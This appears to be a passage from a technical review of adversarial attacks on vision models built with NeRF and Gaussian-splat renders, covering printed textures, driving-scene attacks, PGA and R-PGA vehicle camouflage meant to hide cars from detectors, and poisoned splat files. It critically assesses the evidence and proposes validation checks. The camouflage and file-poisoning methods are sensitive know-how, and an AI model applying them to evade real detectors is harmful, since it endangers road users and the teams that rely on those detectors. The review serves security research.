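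$$\min_{\Theta_G,\,\Theta_M,\,X}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,v}\Bigl[L\bigl(f(t(S(X,\Theta_G,\Theta_M,v))),\,y_{\text{adv}}\bigr)\Bigr]+\beta D$$

Here $\Theta_G$ and $\Theta_M$ are the appearance parameters in the grid and the network, $X$ contains the positions of the mesh's vertices, and $S$ renders the mesh from pose $v$. The loss $L$ falls as the classifier $f$ becomes more confident in the target label $y_{\text{adv}}$. $D$ penalises visible changes, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. EOT varies the pose and distance and applies image changes $t$ such as blur and contrast.

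The program optimises renders of the mesh itself, so errors from the mesh conversion can't undo this attack. The colours also don't depend on viewing direction. The remaining losses come from the texture map, the printer, the light and the camera.

The test also avoids reconstruction errors. Huang and colleagues started from digital objects in IM3D, so there was no real object for the print to match. If the NeRF puts a chair leg in the wrong place, the printer puts it there too, and the photograph still matches the render. The results are therefore weaker evidence about applying a pattern to an existing chair, because a misplaced leg in the NeRF would shift or stretch the pattern on the real chair.

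Adjusting the NeRF's parameters, as TT3D does, helped the attack work on other classifiers more than changing the mesh's colours directly. When the colours were optimised directly against ResNet-101, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of renders with that classifier, but on no more than 8.7% with any of ten others. TT3D's success rates with those ten ranged from 51.5% to 89.1%. Huang and colleagues printed only TT3D's objects, so it is unclear whether adjusting the NeRF's parameters also helps an attack work after printing.

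### The same meshes in other renderers

Before printing anything, Huang and colleagues rendered the altered meshes in two other programs, Blender and MeshLab. The attack's success rate against ResNet-101 was 88.98% in Nvdiffrast (the original mesh renderer), 83.88% in Blender and 60.74% in MeshLab. They conclude that there was "no significant performance degradation" across renderers.

That description is reasonable for Blender's result with ResNet-101, but not for MeshLab's. If all 100 objects went through each program, chance alone could plausibly explain Blender's 5-point drop but not MeshLab's 28-point drop. This holds even in the most uncertain case, where each object fools the classifier either always or never. In MeshLab, the attack's success rate fell by almost a third with no printer, real light or camera involved.

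The next table compares these results with those for photographs of printed objects, described below. The "other ten" columns show the average success rate across the classifiers that Huang and colleagues did not use to optimise the attack.

| Images | Optimised against ResNet-101: same classifier | Other ten | Optimised against DenseNet-121: same classifier | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvdiffrast renders | 89.0% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 51.1% |
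| Blender renders | 83.9% | 47.9% | 88.8% | 35.3% |
| MeshLab renders | 60.7% | 48.7% | 74.7% | 39.2% |
| Photographs of printed objects | 83.1% | 51.6% | 82.4% | 38.1% |

Rendering in Blender barely reduced the attack's success against ResNet-101 but cut its average success against the other ten classifiers by more than 17 points. Changing the renderer can therefore matter much more when the tester doesn't know the target classifier in advance.

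### The printed objects

Huang and colleagues printed 20 objects on a colour 3D printer, ten with textures optimised against ResNet-101 and ten against DenseNet-121. They placed each object on three backgrounds, filmed it with a phone while slowly circling it, and took 200 frames from each video. ResNet-101 assigned the target label to 81.30%, 76.45% and 91.55% of frames, depending on the background. For DenseNet-121, the rates were 79.30%, 83.25% and 84.50%.

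This is strong evidence that an attack designed on renders can still work after printing. Huang and colleagues chose the target labels at random, and a classifier would very rarely label a loaf of bread "stove" by accident. Ordinary classifier errors are therefore less likely to explain this result than that of ViewFool's phone test, where any wrong label counted. The attack also worked on new backgrounds, although the optimisation had used only plain white.

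Each rate comes from only ten objects, however, so its standard error could be as large as about 12 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues picked the 100 digital objects at random from 30 categories, but they don't say how they chose the 20 to print. That choice affects the estimate of how much success the attack lost. If they chose at random, the average success rate against ResNet-101 fell from about 89% on renders to 83% on photographs. If they printed the ten objects that worked best on renders, those probably started near 100%, and the loss was about 17 points. Reporting the printed objects' success rates on renders would show how large the loss was.

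For the other ten classifiers, the averages on photographs were within about four points of those in Blender and MeshLab. Changing the renderer may therefore be an easy way to estimate how well an attack will transfer to a classifier the designer did not use. However, the photographs show only 20 of the objects, and for ResNet-101 itself the MeshLab renders greatly underestimated the attack's success.

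### An attack inside a reconstructed driving scene

The background didn't need to match anything in TT3D, but it matters for a car that steers by camera because it shows the road. *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attacks designed in a NeRF of a driving scene also work in the scene itself.

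One NeRF modelled the scene, and separate NeRFs modelled the objects to be inserted. A driving model steered a simulated car through the combined renders while a program changed the objects' colours to push the car as far as possible from its intended path. The program calculated gradients through the whole drive, because an image that alters the steering also alters every later image. The inserted objects' colours did not depend on viewing direction.

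The first scene was a junction in CARLA, the conventional driving simulator, which stood in for the real world. The NeRF was built from 1,800 CARLA images, and the attack used two small cars and three fire hydrants. The second scene was a real room with a square track and a small robot car. The inserted object there was a flat square texture. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues first added it digitally to the robot's camera images, then displayed it on a 27-inch monitor beside the track.

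The table shows the total deviation from the centre of the lane or track over a drive. Figures for drives with an attack are averages over five attacks. The CARLA and robot figures are on different scales.

| Test | No attack, actual scene | Attack in the NeRF | Random texture, actual scene | Attack in the actual scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,193 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 1,476 | 2,101 |
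| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 1,158 | 2,240 |
| Robot, texture drawn into images | 48 | 157 | 46 | 248 |
| Robot, texture on monitor | 48 | 157 | 47 | 76 |

The attacks caused 28% to 45% as much extra deviation in CARLA as in the NeRF. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues attribute the drop to visual flaws in the reconstruction. The background is the most likely source, because they inserted the objects by layering their renders over CARLA's images, so the objects looked nearly the same in both tests. A small steering error early in the drive also changes every later camera image, which can magnify the effect of a slight difference between the NeRF and CARLA images.

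The robot results help separate the effect of the reconstructed background from that of the display. The attack was stronger when the computer drew the texture into real camera images than it was in the NeRF, so the reconstructed room was accurate enough for the attack to carry over. When a monitor displayed the same texture, the average fell from 248 to 76. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues suspect that the monitor changed the texture's appearance. They used a monitor to simplify the lighting and to avoid manufacturing complex adversarial objects, which is hard, so this test did not involve printing either.

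The monitor result is also uncertain. Its standard deviation was 48 over five attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 16 to 136, which includes the deviation of 48 in normal driving. The texture probably had a real effect, because the robot left the track on some runs, but a few large departures and several nearly normal drives would give the same average.

Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues say that attacks transfer if the reconstruction is "sufficiently close" to the real scene, but their experiments don't show how close it has to be. They made only one reconstruction of each scene and gave no image-quality score for either. To find a threshold, they could have refitted the room's NeRF with, say, 2,000, 500 and 100 photographs and repeated the attack with each version.

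A single threshold might not be enough. In another CARLA test, the objects were moved as well as recoloured, and the driving model was more robust. On the right turn, the deviation was about as large in CARLA (2,707) as in the NeRF (2,682). On the straight road in CARLA, the deviation was slightly smaller with the attack (1,194) than without it (1,248).

The driving models had also been trained partly on NeRF images. The robot's training set contained 9,584 real images and 12,000 renders, so that the model wouldn't fail merely because renders look slightly different from photographs. The attacks are therefore less likely to depend on obvious rendering flaws, but a model trained only on photographs might respond differently.

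### Adv3D, NeRFail and AdvIRL

Three other attacks on NeRFs have much less physical evidence to support them. *Adv3D* (Li, Lian and Chen, 2023) optimises the texture of a NeRF car so that detectors miss other objects nearby. The car came from an image generator, not from photographs of a particular vehicle. Li and colleagues tested the attack by pasting renders of the car into driving photographs from nuScenes.

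As a control, they also pasted in the car with its ordinary texture. The mAP of BEVDet, a 3D object detector, was 30.7 on the original photographs, 23.4 with the ordinary car and 13.2 with the adversarial one. The ordinary car accounts for 7.3 of the 17.5 points lost, or about 42%. It lowered the score because it blocked the view of some objects and because the dataset had no label for it, so any detection of it counted as an error.

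Li and colleagues say their work includes "extensive real-world experiments", but all their numerical results come from these composite images. They show a physical reproduction in a supplementary video but give no success rate for it. They base their claim of realism on the NeRF's photographic appearance, the car's ordinary shape, and textures that remain effective from many positions and angles. They also suggest printing the texture for a single part of a car, such as its side. They acknowledge that the light on the pasted car doesn't match the light in the photographs and that this could cause problems in the real world.

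*NeRFail* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the source photographs instead of the object. It adds small perturbations to some of them so that a classifier fails on the NeRF's renders, including views that the attack did not use. A second NeRF trained on the same altered photographs reproduces the effect, so the attack isn't tied to one fit. In their summary, Jiang and colleagues describe results on renders and do not claim a physical test. The perturbation is in the image files, so new photographs of the real object would not contain it.

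*AdvIRL* (Nguyen, Ergezer and Green, 2024) states that it studies digital attacks, and it includes no physical test. Its program uses reinforcement learning to adjust the parameters of Instant-NGP, a grid-based NeRF, until CLIP mislabels the renders. CLIP labelled a truck "cannon" in 15 of 20 renders and a horse "triceratops" in 8 of 20. The paper describes these results as evidence of practical risk because the errors persist across several angles and distances. But the program can change any of about 13 million parameters, and nothing requires the result to be a solid surface with printable colours. Someone would still have to convert the altered truck into such a surface and test it again.

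### Physical tests since 2025

Newer physical tests often begin with an existing mesh. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the textures of objects that a robot handles. It copies the simulator's camera, object positions and lighting into a second renderer that can calculate gradients. Chen, Huang and colleagues report task failure rates of up to 96.7% in experiments that included a real robot. Lee and colleagues also optimise a texture on a mesh and report that the attack works in the real world. These results are evidence that printed textures are a threat to robots, but neither attack uses a radiance field, so the results can't be used to assess a radiance field's errors.

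*AdvScene* compares photographs with Gaussian-splat renders more directly. The researchers printed patches for seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from many positions. They then inserted the same patches into Gaussian reconstructions of the scenes and rendered them from the matching camera poses. They optimised each patch from one view, so the attack had little opportunity to exploit rendering errors in the other views.

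Overall, the patches made a vision transformer choose the target label on 45.26% of photographs and 45.96% of renders, but the gap was larger at some distances. The table shows some of the results, along with those for a simpler method that warps the flat patch and pastes it onto a render of the clean scene.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Gaussian renders | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
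| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

Up close and at a steep angle, the pasted patch seemed to work 60% of the time, while the real one almost never did. The Gaussian renders matched the real result there. But at 3 metres or more they overstated the success rate by about 70%, perhaps because the object covers few pixels at that distance and small errors in the reconstruction or camera pose matter more. The later tests therefore used only near and medium distances. The comparison covered only success rates, so false findings and missed failures may have cancelled out.

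Shrestha and colleagues attached small printed decals to die-cast vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal. No attack succeeded, and from this they calculated an upper limit of 13.3% for the physical success rate. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%. At 95% confidence, the 13.3% limit corresponds to 21 trials. If the physical success rate were also 12.1%, all 21 trials would fail about 7% of the time, so the test can't establish that printing weakened the attack.

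## Vehicle camouflage optimised on Gaussian splats: the problem of lighting

Vehicle camouflage is a printed pattern that covers part of a car and makes object detectors miss the car. TT3D gave its mesh fixed colours before the attack began, so the printer had one pattern to reproduce. An attack directly on Gaussian splats starts without such a pattern, because each Gaussian's colour can change with the camera angle. If the optimiser uses this view-dependent colour, the camouflage can work on renders from every side and still be impossible to print.

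### How one patch comes to have several colours

The brightness that a camera records from a matte car door is the paint's reflectance multiplied by the light that reaches it. A glossy door also reflects the sky and the street, and these reflections shift as the camera moves. Ordinary Gaussian splatting doesn't separate paint from light. It fits one colour function to the combined result:

$$\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{d})=\mathbf{k}_0Y_0+\sum_{j=1}^{15}\mathbf{k}_jY_j(\mathbf{d})$$

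Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the viewing direction and the $Y_j$ are the spherical harmonics, of which only $Y_0$ is constant. The base colour, set by $\mathbf{k}_0$, includes any shade or sunlight that fell on the door when it was photographed. The other weights mostly encode reflections. This baked-in lighting does little harm as long as the program only renders the car as it stood during the capture.

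An attack then adjusts the same weights to lower the detector's confidence that a car is present. The model doesn't separate the weights for paint from those for light, so the optimiser can change the reflections too. *R-PGA* calls the result cross-view texture inconsistency.

Suppose a detector misses the car from the left only when the brightness of one patch on the door is near 50, and from the right only when it is near 200. A simplified Gaussian can represent the patch with a brightness of $125+kx$, where $x$ is the sideways part of the viewing direction. For cameras 45 degrees to either side, $x$ is −0.71 and 0.71, so $k=106$ gives 50 and 200, and the attack works on both renders. A painted patch has the same brightness from both sides in the same light, so it works from one side if painted at 50 or 200, and from neither at 125. Even with a perfect printer, the attack success rate falls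 from 100% on renders to at most 50% on photographs.

More generally, let $L_v(T)$ be the detector's confidence from view $v$ when the car shows pattern $T$. Over $n$ views,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\min_{T}L_v(T)\;\le\;\min_{T}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}L_v(T)$$

Directional colours let the optimiser vary the camouflage pattern between views, so it can reach a lower adversarial loss than is possible with an ordinary print, which has one pattern for all views. Averaging over many views, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does, doesn't solve the problem, because the pattern can still differ between those views. This variation is limited because a Gaussian's colour can change only smoothly with viewing direction, and neighbouring views still look much alike.

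### PGA: one base colour for every direction

Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, present PGA, which they describe as the first physical attack framework built on Gaussian splatting. They identify another cause of changing colours besides the spherical harmonics. If a Gaussian lies slightly beneath the car's surface, its neighbours hide it from some angles and reveal it from others, so a patch can change colour even if each Gaussian keeps the same colour from every side.

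PGA addresses both causes. During reconstruction, extra loss terms pull the Gaussians onto the surface. During the attack, PGA changes only the base colour $\mathbf{k}_0$, which shifts a Gaussian's colour equally in all viewing directions. It then extracts a mesh with a fixed texture. In their supplement, Lou and colleagues show that without these measures the camouflage pattern differs visibly between views, which they say makes it difficult to use on a real car.

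However, the base colours still contain the lighting from the capture, and the other weights still contain the old reflections. PGA can brighten or darken a finished render, but it can't change the direction of the sunlight. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* criticises this kind of adjustment because it doesn't fully account for the object's shape and how light interacts with it. For example, brightening a render lightens both sides of the car, even though evening sun would light only one.

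PGA also includes a step meant to keep the camouflage from depending on a particular background. Before each update, it adds noise to the background to help the detector find the car, then optimises the camouflage against the resulting image. The noise can change each pixel value by at most 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale if the values run from 0 to 1. Typical splatting errors are far larger, so this step probably gives little protection against them.

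Both PGA and R-PGA measure success by average precision (AP), here on a scale from 0 to 1, where a lower AP means a stronger attack. A detection counts as correct if its box and the true box have an IoU of at least 0.5. In the CARLA simulator, Faster R-CNN's AP was about 0.83 for the unaltered car and 0.036 under the full attack. Removing either the background noise or the measures against changing colours raised AP to at least 0.080, so both help, but most of the attack's effect in CARLA remains when one is removed.

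Lou and colleagues also tested PGA on a full-size car. They filmed a Golf Sportsvan from all around with a drone, and PGA used 282 frames to reconstruct the car and design the camouflage. They then applied the pattern as stickers and filmed the car again. Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 0.885 to 0.257, which is good evidence that camouflage designed on splats can work physically. This test is closer than TT3D's to the case of someone photographing an existing object, because the camouflage was applied to the same car that had been filmed. But Lou and colleagues don't report AP on renders of that car, so it is unknown how much effectiveness the camouflage lost between render and photograph.

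### R-PGA: separating the paint from the light

*R-PGA* extends PGA, with some of the same researchers. It replaces the single colour function with separate properties for each Gaussian. Albedo is the surface's own colour, roughness and metallicity determine how it reflects, and the normal is the direction it faces. To find the brightness $B$ of a point $\mathbf{x}$ as the camera sees it, the program adds up the light that the point reflects towards the camera:

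$$B(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w})=\int \rho(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u},\mathbf{w})\,E(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\cos\theta_{\mathbf{u}}\;d\mathbf{u}$$

Here $E$ is the light arriving from direction $\mathbf{u}$, $\rho$ is the share that the surface reflects towards the camera in direction $\mathbf{w}$, and $\theta_{\mathbf{u}}$ is the angle between the arriving light and the normal. The integral adds up the light from every direction in front of the surface. Most of that light comes from an environment map, an image of the surroundings that the program can replace to simulate noon, dusk or an overcast sky.

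The attack changes only the albedo, so the optimiser can't give a patch a different pattern for each camera. A glossy patch can still look brighter from one side, as a real sticker can. Restricting the attack to albedo removes the source of attacks that succeed at $\mathbf{k}_j$ but can't be printed, and it lets the program test the same pattern under many kinds of light.

The separation of material from lighting is an estimate, because a dark surface in strong light and a pale surface in weak light can produce the same photograph. An error in the estimated roughness would give the camouflage the wrong highlights. A sticker with a different finish from the photographed surface would have the same effect, though *R-PGA* does not test this.

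#### Replaced backgrounds

Separating material from lighting across the whole scene made the reconstruction fail, because the outer parts of the scene appeared in too few photographs and errors in shape, material and lighting made one another worse. R-PGA therefore reconstructs only the car. An image-translation network generates the background from the original photograph, the relit car and the new environment map.

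This keeps floaters in the surroundings out of the images and prevents obvious lighting mismatches, such as a car in evening light on a street at noon. But the background is now partly synthetic, and because the network was trained on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, its streets may resemble the simulator more than real ones. The program renders only the camouflaged area of the car and copies the windows, wheels and other uncovered parts from the source photograph. The copied parts contain no reconstruction errors, but they may keep their original lighting.

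#### Sampling the hard conditions

Because EOT optimises only the average, an attack can still fail from certain angles or in certain light. R-PGA divides the possible combinations of angle, distance and lighting into groups, and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each group. After each attempt it updates the score and the probability $P_i$ of choosing that group again:

$$s_i\leftarrow\mu s_i+(1-\mu)L_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

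Here $L_i$ is the detector's confidence in its detection of the car, so a high score means the attack keeps failing. The settings are $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=1$. All scores start at 10, which makes the program visit untried groups first. If $L_i$ is a single confidence between 0 and 1, the hardest group eventually gets at most 2.7 times as many visits as the easiest.

This sampling can make the camouflage less likely to fail because of a small difference between a render and a photograph, though it doesn't reduce that difference. It may also waste effort on conditions that are difficult only because a rendering error happens to help the detector.

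*R-PGA* says the sampling "guarantees consistent robustness against environmental variations", and supports this with a proof that the sampling minimises an upper bound on the worst loss. For $M$ groups, the bound can exceed the worst loss by up to $\tau\log M$, or 6.9 for 1,000 groups when $\tau=1$, which is too loose to guarantee much about a confidence that can't exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the scores equal the current losses, but the program uses running averages from earlier versions of the pattern.

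### Evidence from the simulator

*R-PGA* removes one component of its method at a time and measures average precision (AP) in CARLA, averaged over six detectors. It designs the camouflage against one of the six, YOLOv3.

| Version | Average AP |
|---|---|
| No camouflage | 0.6126 |
| Without relightable reconstruction | 0.1261 |
| Without replaced backgrounds | 0.1073 |
| Without sampling of hard conditions | 0.0968 |
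| Full R-PGA | 0.0677 |

Leaving out relightable reconstruction weakened the attack in CARLA more than any other omission, nearly doubling the detectors' AP. Even with baked-in lighting, the attack removed 79% of the detectors' original AP, compared with 89% for the full method.

These results also favour R-PGA's background generator, which learned from the simulator that supplied the test images. They don't measure how much of the attack's success existed only on splat renders. For the CARLA tests, the researchers moved the optimised colours from the splat to a conventional car model, which removed any effect that relied on changing colours. They could have measured that effect by also running the detectors on splat renders with the same patterns and camera poses.

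### From the simulator to a printed car

For physical tests, both groups of researchers printed their camouflage as stickers and put them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. The table also includes PGA's test on the full-size car. The last column shows the AP for the camouflaged car as a share of the AP for the unaltered car.

| Attack and detector | Test | AP without camouflage | AP with camouflage | Share remaining |
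|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGA, Faster R-CNN | CARLA | 0.832 | 0.036 | 4% |
| PGA, Faster R-CNN | Model car at 50 cm | 0.861 | 0.209 | 24% |
| PGA, Faster R-CNN | Model car at 100 cm | 0.902 | 0.218 | 24% |
| PGA, Faster R-CNN | Full-size car | 0.885 | 0.257 | 29% |
| R-PGA, YOLOv3 | CARLA | 0.5251 | 0.0227 | 4% |
| R-PGA, YOLOv3 | Model car | 0.9131 | 0.2840 | 31% |

Both attacks reduced AP to about 4% of its original value in the CARLA simulator and to between 24% and 31% in photographs of physical cars. The camouflage clearly worked on the physical cars, but much less well than in simulation.

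The two R-PGA rows aren't strictly comparable. The CARLA tests showed the car from ten heights, from level with it to directly overhead, at distances of 5 to 20 metres and in six kinds of weather, including darkness and fog. The model car tests used only two camera angles, 30 and 60 degrees above horizontal, and three light levels. Their distances of 20 to 50 centimetres correspond to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. YOLOv3 performed poorly on many of the CARLA views even without camouflage, so its AP there started at only 0.5251. A weaker attack can defeat a detector that already performs poorly. *R-PGA* also doesn't make clear whether the model car's pattern came from a reconstruction of that model.

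PGA's results allow a fairer comparison. With the CARLA camera at 30 degrees, Faster R-CNN's AP for the unaltered car was 0.870, almost the same as for the model car at 50 centimetres. The camouflage reduced it to 0.046 in CARLA and 0.209 on the model. Easier views therefore probably don't explain most of the camouflage's loss of effectiveness in the physical test. The printer, the fit of the stickers, the real light and the camera could all have contributed, and the test can't separate their effects.

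Ordinary stickers might also confuse a detector, and neither test includes a harmless pattern as a control. DTA, an older and weaker camouflage, is a rough substitute. It lowered YOLOv3's AP on the model car only from 0.913 to 0.833, so covering the car with coloured stickers isn't enough to produce R-PGA's result.

The physical test also shows how the camouflage performed in different light. ACTIVE, RAUCA-E2E and GCAC are earlier methods based on conventional 3D models.

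| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.008 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.153 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.232 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.581 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.179 |

R-PGA had the lowest AP in all three conditions, but its AP almost doubled from normal to low light. ACTIVE's results varied slightly less. The table supports the claim that R-PGA is the strongest attack of the group, but does not clearly show that relighting made its camouflage less sensitive to light than ACTIVE's.

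R-PGA's lead also shrank outside the simulator. In CARLA, AP was about five times as high with RAUCA-E2E's camouflage as with R-PGA's, but on the model car it was only 1.2 times as high. *R-PGA* names RAUCA-E2E as the best competitor and reports a lead of 6.12 percentage points, but ACTIVE came closer, with an average of 0.3283, which reduces the lead to 4.4 points.

*R-PGA* includes PGA in the simulator tests but not in this physical comparison. PGA would have been the most informative competitor because it also uses Gaussian splats but can't relight them. PGA's own results on the model car aren't a substitute, since they come from a different detector and different photographs. The physical tests in the two works don't show whether separating paint from light makes splat-based camouflage stronger.

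The simulator results also depend heavily on the detector. *R-PGA* tested its camouflage in CARLA on DINO, a transformer-based detector unrelated to the DINOv2 network, and on GLIP, which links objects to written descriptions. DINO's AP fell from 0.8993 to 0.7421 and GLIP's from 0.9387 to 0.6749, so they kept 83% and 72% of their original AP, compared with 4% for YOLOv3. The paper's claim that the camouflage is "effectively compromising even the most advanced large-scale vision systems" is too strong, because both detectors usually still found the car and neither was new in 2026. If the attack weakened as much between the simulator and a real car for these detectors as it did for YOLOv3, it might have little effect on them, but *R-PGA* doesn't test them on a real car.

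### When changing colour is the attack

PGA and R-PGA try to prevent colours from changing with the viewpoint, but other attacks depend on that change. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a splat of a car that looks ordinary from the ground, like a road from above, and like a stop sign from behind. They rendered a digital car 210 times in Blender, using a different texture for each group of viewpoints, then fitted one splat to all the images. YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of 110 ordinary views and missed it in 78 of 80 overhead views.

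Those numbers overstate the effect of the disguise, because YOLOv8 often misses cars seen from above. In *ComplicitSplat*, a longer study by many of the same researchers, YOLOv8 found one unaltered car in only about a third of the overhead test views. *ComplicitSplat* corrects for this by counting an attack as successful only if the detector had found the unaltered car from the same viewpoint. By that measure, the road texture still worked against YOLOv8 in all 50 eligible views, but against YOLOv3 in only 14 of 126.

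*ComplicitSplat* also reports an attack on a "real-world capture". The researchers took two identical model cars, left one blue and painted the other to look like a road. They scanned each with the Polycam app and aligned the two resulting textured meshes in Blender. They rendered the blue car from ground level and the painted car from above, then trained one splat on the combined images. Attack success rates ranged from 18.6% for YOLOv3 to 98.5% for Faster R-CNN, all measured on renders of that splat.

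The physical objects were therefore only sources for the 3D model. No single car in the room looked blue from the ground and like a road from above, so the detectors never received a photograph of one. *ComplicitSplat* says the attacks "remain effective when applied to real-world images", but the test doesn't show that they transfer to physical objects. Someone could paint only a real car's roof to look like a road, since the roof is hard to see from the ground. But ordinary paint can't make the same face of a sign look like a stop sign from the side and a clock from the front, as the study's stop sign does.

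Limiting the directional colours doesn't stop the attack. With only a base colour for each Gaussian, YOLOv3's AP on a car disguised as grass was 0.475 from above, compared with 0.485 when the colours could vary with viewing direction. This test covered only overhead views, though, and according to a later version of *ComplicitSplat*, the directional colours matter mainly for hiding the disguise from other viewpoints. Even with fixed colours, different Gaussians can be visible from different sides, as Lou and colleagues found when they designed PGA.

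The risk is to people who rely on the splat itself. A robotics team might download a reconstructed street to train or test a detector, and the file may come without its source photographs. An attacker who altered those photographs could hide a car from every simulated drone without knowing which detector the team uses. Hull and colleagues also describe DAGGER, which needs access to both the finished splat and the detector. DAGGER changes the splat's colours directly, and after 11 steps it made Faster R-CNN label a car "person" with more than 70% confidence.

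A detector on a real drone would be unaffected by either change to the file, unless the team had trained it on the altered scene. In a robustness test, such a splat could produce many false findings that agree across detectors. Two published defences, DefenseSplat and DEGauss, were unreliable in the later tests of *ComplicitSplat*. They partly restored detection of the stop sign, but not of the car disguised as grass. The attack had reduced the car's detection score from 52.8 to 24.8, and the defences lowered it further, to between 0.1 and 13.3. A photograph of the real car from above would reveal the disguise immediately.

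## How to check a finding on real objects and photographs

Photographing the real object is the best test of a finding made on renders, but it takes time, and a search can return more suspicious views than is practical to photograph. Quicker checks can rule out some of them first. Suppose a search finds that the classifier labels a render of the rocking chair "ladder" when the camera is above and behind it. The quickest checks of this finding need only a computer, while stronger ones need photographs. If the attack also alters the chair, someone has to make the altered version before it can be photographed.

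### Checks that need no new photographs

A researcher with 200 photographs of the chair can fit one model to half of them, run the search on it, and then render the suspicious pose from a second model fitted to the other half. If the "ladder" label came from a floater, the second model probably lacks that floater and the label will disappear.

This helps more when the two models make different errors. In the earlier example, with 1,000 views searched and a rendering-error variance of 0.25, the classifier also failed on a photograph from the worst view about 25% of the time. Suppose the check model's errors are the same size as the original model's and independent of them. The check model's loss at the selected pose then averages 2.90, with a variance of $0.20+0.25=0.45$, so it exceeds the failure threshold of 3.2 in 32.5% of cases. Both this loss and the loss on the photograph exceed the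 threshold in 17.0% of cases. A failure that appears in both models is real about $17.0/32.5=52\%$ of the time, while one that the check model doesn't reproduce is still real about 12% of the time.

The gain will usually be smaller, because the two models share some errors, such as baked-in lighting and surfaces that nobody photographed. Walking around the chair again to take a second set of photographs, at other heights and another time of day, should make the errors more independent than splitting one set between the models, which would also leave each with half as many views.

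Rendering the same 3D model with different software can reveal rendering faults, such as jagged edges or a mistake in colour conversion, but not errors in the model itself, such as floaters or a misplaced chair leg. A finding that disappears in the new renderer may still hold for real objects, because in tests by Huang and colleagues one attack worked less often in MeshLab than on photographs of printed objects.

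A digital object can supply an exact reference image from any pose. A researcher can therefore fit a radiance field to images of a digital chair, run the search, and compare renders with the original at thousands of poses, including those where the search found nothing. Dong and colleagues made this comparison at one pose per object. The full comparison measures how often the whole procedure produces false findings or misses failures, but it can't confirm a particular finding about a real chair. It will also understate the errors unless the researcher adds the defects of a phone capture to the input images.

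### Photographs that already exist

For a stronger check, the photographer can circle the chair once more before the search, at heights the main pass missed, and leave those photographs out when fitting the model. After the search, the researcher takes the held-out photographs nearest the suspicious pose, renders the model from exactly their poses, and compares the classifier's outputs on the photographs and the renders.

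If the classifier labels photographs taken a few degrees to either side of the adversarial pose "ladder", the finding is probably real. If it labels the renders "ladder" but the matching photographs "rocking chair", the reconstruction is unreliable in that area. If it labels both correctly, the result is inconclusive, because the failure may cover only a narrow range of angles. The held-out poses also can't fully test for a selection effect because, unlike the pose the search found, they weren't chosen for high loss.

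CO3D and MVImgNet are public collections of videos in which someone moves a camera around an everyday object, with an estimated camera pose for each frame. They cover many more objects than one laboratory could easily film. A researcher can fit a model to some frames of each video and use the held-out frames to count false findings and missed failures. With 200 objects and a failure rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

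The main weakness of these collections is the camera's path. If a video circles an object at 20 degrees above the horizontal, its frames come within 5 degrees of only about 16% of the directions in the upper hemisphere. A search over all viewpoints will mostly select poses with no frame nearby. Limiting the search to the camera's path solves this but excludes failures from steep angles. The held-out frames should also form a continuous block, because a frame with training frames on both sides tests the model where it is most accurate.

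Researchers can't use existing videos of an object to confirm an attack that alters it. *AdvScene* reconstructed 59 CO3D scenes, added adversarial patches to the reconstructions, and rendered each scene from 2,457 poses and camera settings. Researchers can check the unaltered reconstructions against the original frames, but not the patched ones, because nobody photographed those objects with the patches attached.

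### Pairing each photograph with a render

A researcher can test the finding directly by taking a new photograph from the adversarial pose. The camera only needs to be near that pose, because the researcher can estimate where it was and render the model again from there. *AdvScene* used this method in its physical test, which averaged about 305 images per scene across seven scenes. Structure-from-motion software can place the new photographs in the model's coordinates if some of them overlap with the original ones.

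The render needs the same focal length, crop and resizing as the photograph. Small errors in the estimated pose will remain, and an error of half a degree shifts the chair by about two pixels in an image 224 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. The researcher can render several poses within the likely error and mark the pair as ambiguous if the label changes.

Some adversarial poses are awkward to reproduce with real objects. In the digital tests by Dong and colleagues, several objects appeared upside down. Photographing a real chair that way might require turning it over, which changes the light and shadows as well as the viewpoint.

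Three kinds of control photograph help to identify the cause of a failure:

- Ordinary views, taken on the same day with the same camera, reveal whether the classifier has trouble with this chair in this room from any angle.
- Random views within the search's limits give the failure rate for unusual angles without a search.
- Repeat photographs from a fixed tripod measure how often noise and small changes in light alter the label. If repeat photographs disagree at 5% of poses and renders disagree with photographs at 20%, rendering probably explains most of the disagreement.

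For an altered object, the unaltered version needs photographs from the same poses too.

The researcher should decide how many photographs to take before seeing the classifier's predictions. Otherwise, they may keep moving the phone until a photograph is misclassified, which amounts to another search. If each of 20 photographs has an independent 10% chance of being misclassified, the chance of at least one misclassification is 88%.

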